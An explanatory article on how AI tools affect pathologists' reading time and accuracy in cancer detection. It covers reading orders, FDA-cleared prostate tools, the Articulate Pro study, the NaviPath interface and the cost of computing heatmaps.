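With the AI tool, a pathologist who looks at all 1,000 slides finishes in 14 hours 37 minutes. Without it, at a minute per slide, she would need 16 hours 40 minutes, so the tool saves only 12% of her time. Spending 30 seconds on each unflagged slide would bring the total below eight hours, but one in 163 of those slides contains a cancer that the tool missed. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites research on visual search in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. A hurried search of the unflagged slides might therefore find few of these cancers.

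The 20 seconds cover only deciding whether cancer is present, and a malignant slide also needs a grade. Reading times for detection alone followed a similar pattern with LYNA, as slides without tumour took about three times as long as slides with a macrometastasis.

A more sensitive tool leaves fewer cancers among the unflagged slides, but they are no easier to find. At 99% sensitivity and the same specificity, one cancer would remain among 811 unflagged slides. Lowering the tool's threshold so that it flags more slides usually takes less time than searching the unflagged ones. If that raised sensitivity to 99% and cut specificity to 70%, the tool would flag 369 slides, which take about two hours to check. The extra hour would find four more cancers, whereas searching unflagged slides takes nearly three hours per cancer. This assumes that the pathologist checks the 369th flag as carefully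 as the first. The misses among the many outlines in the CONFIDENT-B trial give some reason to doubt that.

### AI before, during or after the pathologist's reading

A laboratory can show pathologists the AI output before they read a slide, while they read it, or after they have recorded a diagnosis. The times below are for the same 1,000 slides.

| Reading order | Time | Protection against anchoring | Authorised in the US for finding prostate cancer |
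|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, and the pathologist reads only flagged slides | 1 h 2 min | None | No |
| AI alongside, and the pathologist reads every slide | 14 h 37 min | Weak | No |
| AI after an independent reading of every slide | Up to 17 h 42 min | Strongest | Yes |

Having the pathologist read the case before seeing the AI's output takes the most time, because she does all her usual work and then checks the flags. But the AI can't influence her first diagnosis, and she can't stop searching early because a flag is missing. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) recommends this order but describes it as plausible rather than proven. Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that sells pathology software.

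Some evidence from other fields supports the recommendation to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Gu and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists' findings were closer to the AI's when they saw its suggestions from the start. But closer agreement is harmful only where the AI is wrong, and recording a diagnosis first doesn't fully protect against AI errors. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists who had already made an assessment still changed it in a third of cases after seeing wrong AI output without a heatmap.

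The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised very few tools of this kind. *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a count up to late April by the consultancy Innolitics, lists two for finding cancer on prostate slides, Paige Prostate and Ibex Medical Analytics' Galen Second Read. A third prostate product, ArteraAI Prostate, predicts whether a patient will benefit from hormone treatment.

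The two detection tools, Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, are for use after the pathologist's own reading. The US government's device record (AccessGUDID, *Paige Prostate*, 2021) places Paige Prostate's output after the pathologist's "initial diagnostic review". The FDA's clearance documents (2025) limit Galen Second Read to cases that a pathologist has first diagnosed as benign, and exclude using it to rule out cancer or to replace the normal assessment of the slides. Reading only the flagged slides would therefore fall outside the intended use of either product.

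### What second readings find and cost

The FDA based its 2021 authorisation of Paige Prostate on a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slides without the tool and then with it. Their detection of cancer on individual slides improved by 7.3% on average with the tool, which had no effect on their reading of benign slides.

In the main study of Galen Second Read, twelve pathologists read 772 slides, with three pathologists reading each slide. After their own reading, they reviewed any slides the tool had flagged. The study counted a slide as positive if it contained cancer or small clusters of atypical glands suspicious for cancer.

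| | Pathologists alone | With Galen Second Read |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slides recognised | 1,074 of 1,187 readings | 1,115 of 1,187 |
| Benign slides recognised | 1,027 of 1,127 readings | 991 of 1,127 |

The tool helped pathologists correct 41 misses but also led to 36 new false positives. Because it reviews only benign diagnoses, it can prompt pathologists to change a diagnosis from benign to positive but never the reverse, so some loss of specificity is hard to avoid. Extra stains could help pathologists catch some of the false positives before they reach a report.

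Of the 113 positive readings that the pathologists had missed, 72 stayed wrong even with the tool. The FDA's summary does not separate the slides that the tool failed to flag from those where the pathologist rejected a correct flag. In a separate study, the tool flagged 81% of positive slides. If it did equally well here, it flagged about 92 of the 113, and the pathologists dismissed about 50 correct flags. Pathologists can check a flag quickly and still find it hard to judge whether it is correct. Two pathologists corrected none of their misses, while another corrected eight of nine but also changed the readings of 11 benign slides to positive.

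False alarms also add up across a patient's slides. In the separate study of 347 cases first diagnosed as benign, the tool left 91.6% of benign slides unflagged but only 46.9% of benign cases. This is close to the 45% (0.916⁹) expected with nine slides per case and independent errors. A pathologist would therefore have to reopen more than half of the benign cases, but would usually need to look at only a few slides in each.

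### Articulate Pro

Browning and colleagues tested two of the reading orders in live practice. Their study, Articulate Pro, covered 1,613 prostate cases at three English hospitals over about two years. Pathologists worked without AI in a baseline phase, which was followed by a short pilot. They then used Paige Prostate as a second reader, and in the last phase they could see its output from the start of each case. All 11 pathologists were specialists in urological pathology.

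In the second-reader phase, pathologists at two hospitals recorded a diagnosis for 386 cases before opening the AI output. If the AI disagreed about the presence of cancer or the highest grade group, the protocol usually required another stain or a colleague's opinion. This happened in 142 cases (37%). The final report changed in 21 cases, and local panels judged that five of the changes could have affected the patient's care. The hospitals did about seven extra checks for each changed report and 28 for each change that could have affected care. These ratios are approximate because pathologists also chose to check 16 other cases.

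The third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and required checks took too long. Some of that time went to the research forms, so a second reading should be faster in routine work.

The AI and the pathologists often disagreed about grade, which is the main reason so many cases needed checking. They gave the same grade group in 117 of 183 cancer cases at one hospital (kappa 0.51) and 50 of 98 at the other (kappa 0.38). These kappas are unweighted, so they can't be compared with Bulten and colleagues' quadratically weighted ones. Browning and colleagues consider the agreement similar to that between pathologists, but the study's own pathologists had reached a kappa of 0.63 with one another in an earlier grading exercise. That exercise used different cases, but the gap suggests that the AI agreed with these specialists less than they agreed with one another.

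Expecting an AI check may also have changed how pathologists read cases. At one hospital, they diagnosed small clusters of atypical glands in 9.2% of cases in the second-reader phase, compared with about 6% at baseline and 3.9% when the AI output was available throughout. The differences may be random, but Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists might have been overthinking cases so that the AI would not contradict them.

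The study measured the effect on time by comparing the last phase with the baseline.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from receipt to signed report, baseline | 163.4 | 134.4 | 302.7 |
| Hours with AI available throughout | 130.6 | 140.1 | 274.3 |
| Adjusted change in hours (95% confidence interval) | −30.1 (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 (−61.1 to +3.4) |
| Cases needing immunohistochemistry, baseline | 39% | 26% | 40% |
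| Cases needing it with AI | 24% | 14% | 21% |

The hours cover the time from the specimen's arrival in the laboratory to the signed report, including processing and waiting, so they do not show how long pathologists spent reading. Only site A had a statistically significant reduction. At site B, a second pathologist routinely reviews every case in time for a scheduled treatment meeting, so faster reading would not necessarily lead to an earlier report.

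Fewer stains probably explain part of site A's reduction, but not all of it. If each request for immunohistochemistry delayed a report by two days, avoiding it in 15% of cases would save an average of about seven hours per case, well short of 30. The rest could come from faster decisions or, because the study compared different periods, from changes unrelated to AI, such as a lighter workload. Paige took part in designing the study and writing the paper, but not in analysing the data.

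Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey. Six thought AI could save time in reporting, and all eight said they would use it if it were available. Five found the Gleason output easy to interpret, two did not and one was neutral. The group was experienced and interested in AI, so other pathologists might find the output harder to interpret.

### Interfaces that reduce navigation

Pathologists spend part of their time on any slide moving around it. Gu and colleagues designed NaviPath to reduce this work during searches for mitoses. It places numbered boxes on the slide at three sizes, about 2.5 mm, 0.4 mm and 0.06 mm wide, and the smallest surround single cells. Users can double-click a box to zoom to it, or use numbers at the edge of the screen to jump to boxes elsewhere. Sliders control which regions the AI recommends and how many suspected mitoses it displays.

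Fifteen participants, 13 of them residents, searched one slide with a plain viewer and a different one with NaviPath. The slides came from mammary tumours in dogs.

| | Plain viewer | NaviPath |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of pans | 95 | 1 |
| Median number of zooms | 37 | 6 |
| Mitoses in the areas viewed, per minute | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Average recall | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Average precision | 0.40 | 0.78 |
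| Average time per slide | 10 min 27 s | 13 min 8 s |

NaviPath almost eliminated panning, and participants reported much less mental effort. They spent longer on each slide, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They apparently used the time they saved on navigation to examine more suspicious cells. xPath's users also spent longer on each case while finding the work easier. NaviPath's participants had higher average precision and recall than the AI alone, although these differences could be due to chance.

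The number of mitoses per minute partly reflects NaviPath's design, because the tool sends people to the regions where the AI expects the most mitoses. The measure counts mitoses in the areas participants viewed, even those they did not recognise. NaviPath does not help find mitoses that the AI has missed, so a pathologist still has to search unmarked tissue by hand. People can also overlook whole regions without AI. In one example, three participants using the plain viewer all skipped a piece of tissue rich in mitoses, while two of three using NaviPath examined it.

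Jumping between boxes can also conflict with diagnostic rules. One participant pointed out that pathologists have to count mitoses in ten consecutive fields, while NaviPath's shortcuts might lead to fields in different parts of the slide.

Lindvall and colleagues (2021) took another approach, called rapid assisted visual search. Gu and colleagues say it adapts rapid serial visual presentation, which shows images in quick succession at one place on the screen. Pathologists view regions chosen by the AI and can adjust its sensitivity to see more or fewer of them. Gu and colleagues credit the tool with saving time. An adjustable threshold suits this kind of display because checking extra false alarms can take much less work than searching everything the AI left out, as in the batch of 1,000 slides. Participants using NaviPath usually chose a high sensitivity for the same reason.

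### Slow heatmaps, separate viewers and glass slides

Some explanations take so long to compute that a pathologist can't request them during a reading. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) worked with a prostate cancer model whose occlusion heatmaps took 30 to 90 minutes per slide. They looked for a faster method and timed five methods on a slide with 1,499 tiles.

| Method | Time per tile | Time per slide |
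|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 1.0 min |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.2 min |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.2 min |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.11 s | 3.0 min |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.9 min |

CAM (class activation mapping) and HiResCAM are related to Grad-CAM. For this model, all three methods were faster than occlusion and did better in the team's faithfulness test. The team chose HiResCAM, which reduced the time for 87 slides from 3.3 days to two hours. However, a pathologist who reviewed the heatmaps found that HiResCAM produced many more false positive labels than CAM, so speed and faithfulness are not the only things to consider when choosing which heatmaps to show.

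At those rates, occlusion heatmaps for 1,000 slides would take about 38 days on the same computer, and HiResCAM heatmaps about 23 hours. A laboratory could save time by computing heatmaps only for flagged slides, or only for the tile a pathologist clicks on. A single tile would take about a second even with occlusion.

Opening a second program also takes time. The FDA cleared Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read for use with their own viewers. In the Articulate Pro study, two hospitals read slides in a Philips viewer and opened the AI results in Paige's, while the third used Paige's viewer for both. One of the two hospitals that used both viewers had to export its slides overnight. One hospital, site A, could open the results directly from its laboratory record system, and it was the only site where reporting became significantly faster. Direct access may have helped, but site A also contributed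 the most cases, and its pathologists had the most practice.

Most US laboratories still make their primary diagnoses from glass slides under a microscope, according to Innolitics. To use these tools, they face the larger obstacle of scanning the slides and persuading pathologists to work on a screen. Gu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reading scans can take longer, mainly because of panning and zooming. In Huo and colleagues' study of Gleason grading, however, average times with a microscope and on a screen were almost identical. If reading on a screen is slower, the delay could cancel out a modest time saving from AI, so a laboratory that still uses glass should compare AI-assisted reading with reading under a microscope rather than with unassisted reading on a screen.

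### When to open an explanation

An explanation saves time only if it replaces a longer check. Suppose it takes e seconds to open and understand, and has a probability p of correctly settling a question that would otherwise take L seconds. It saves time on average if:

p × L > e, or equivalently p > e ÷ L

For an explanation that takes 15 seconds, the threshold varies greatly with the alternative:

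| Question | Alternative check | Lowest useful probability |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious mark | 5-second look at the tissue | None, since the look is quicker |
| A doubtful cell | 1-minute closer examination | 25% |
| A disputed grade | 10-minute second opinion | 2.5% |

Explanations can therefore help most in difficult disagreements, provided they address the disputed point. A heatmap that highlights a gland does little to help the pathologist decide whether it is pattern 3 or pattern 4. If the pathologist skips the second opinion because of the heatmap, this saves ten minutes but doesn't make the grade more reliable.

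NaviPath's users seem to have followed a similar rule. They usually judged a suspected mitosis by glancing at its box. If they were unsure, they zoomed in and could open a card with the AI's probability, a confidence level and a heatmap. They rated the cards 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness, but also rated them the feature that took the most effort. One participant used the card to confirm an assessment they had already made, which gives little protection when the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake. Four others ignored NaviPath's written explanations of larger regions and relied on the ranking numbers, which they could read faster.

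Gu and colleagues did not report how often participants opened the cards. In the group's later study of majority voting, participants opened the details for only about 15% of the AI's boxes. Low use is not necessarily a problem, because most marks may be easy to judge from the tissue. In the batch of 1,000 slides, spending 15 seconds on an explanation for every flagged slide would add 46 minutes to the hour of checking, while doing so for 15% of them would add seven minutes. Neither would help with the five missed cancers, because the AI did not flag those slides. For example, Galen Second Read provides no score or heatmap for a slide it does not flag.
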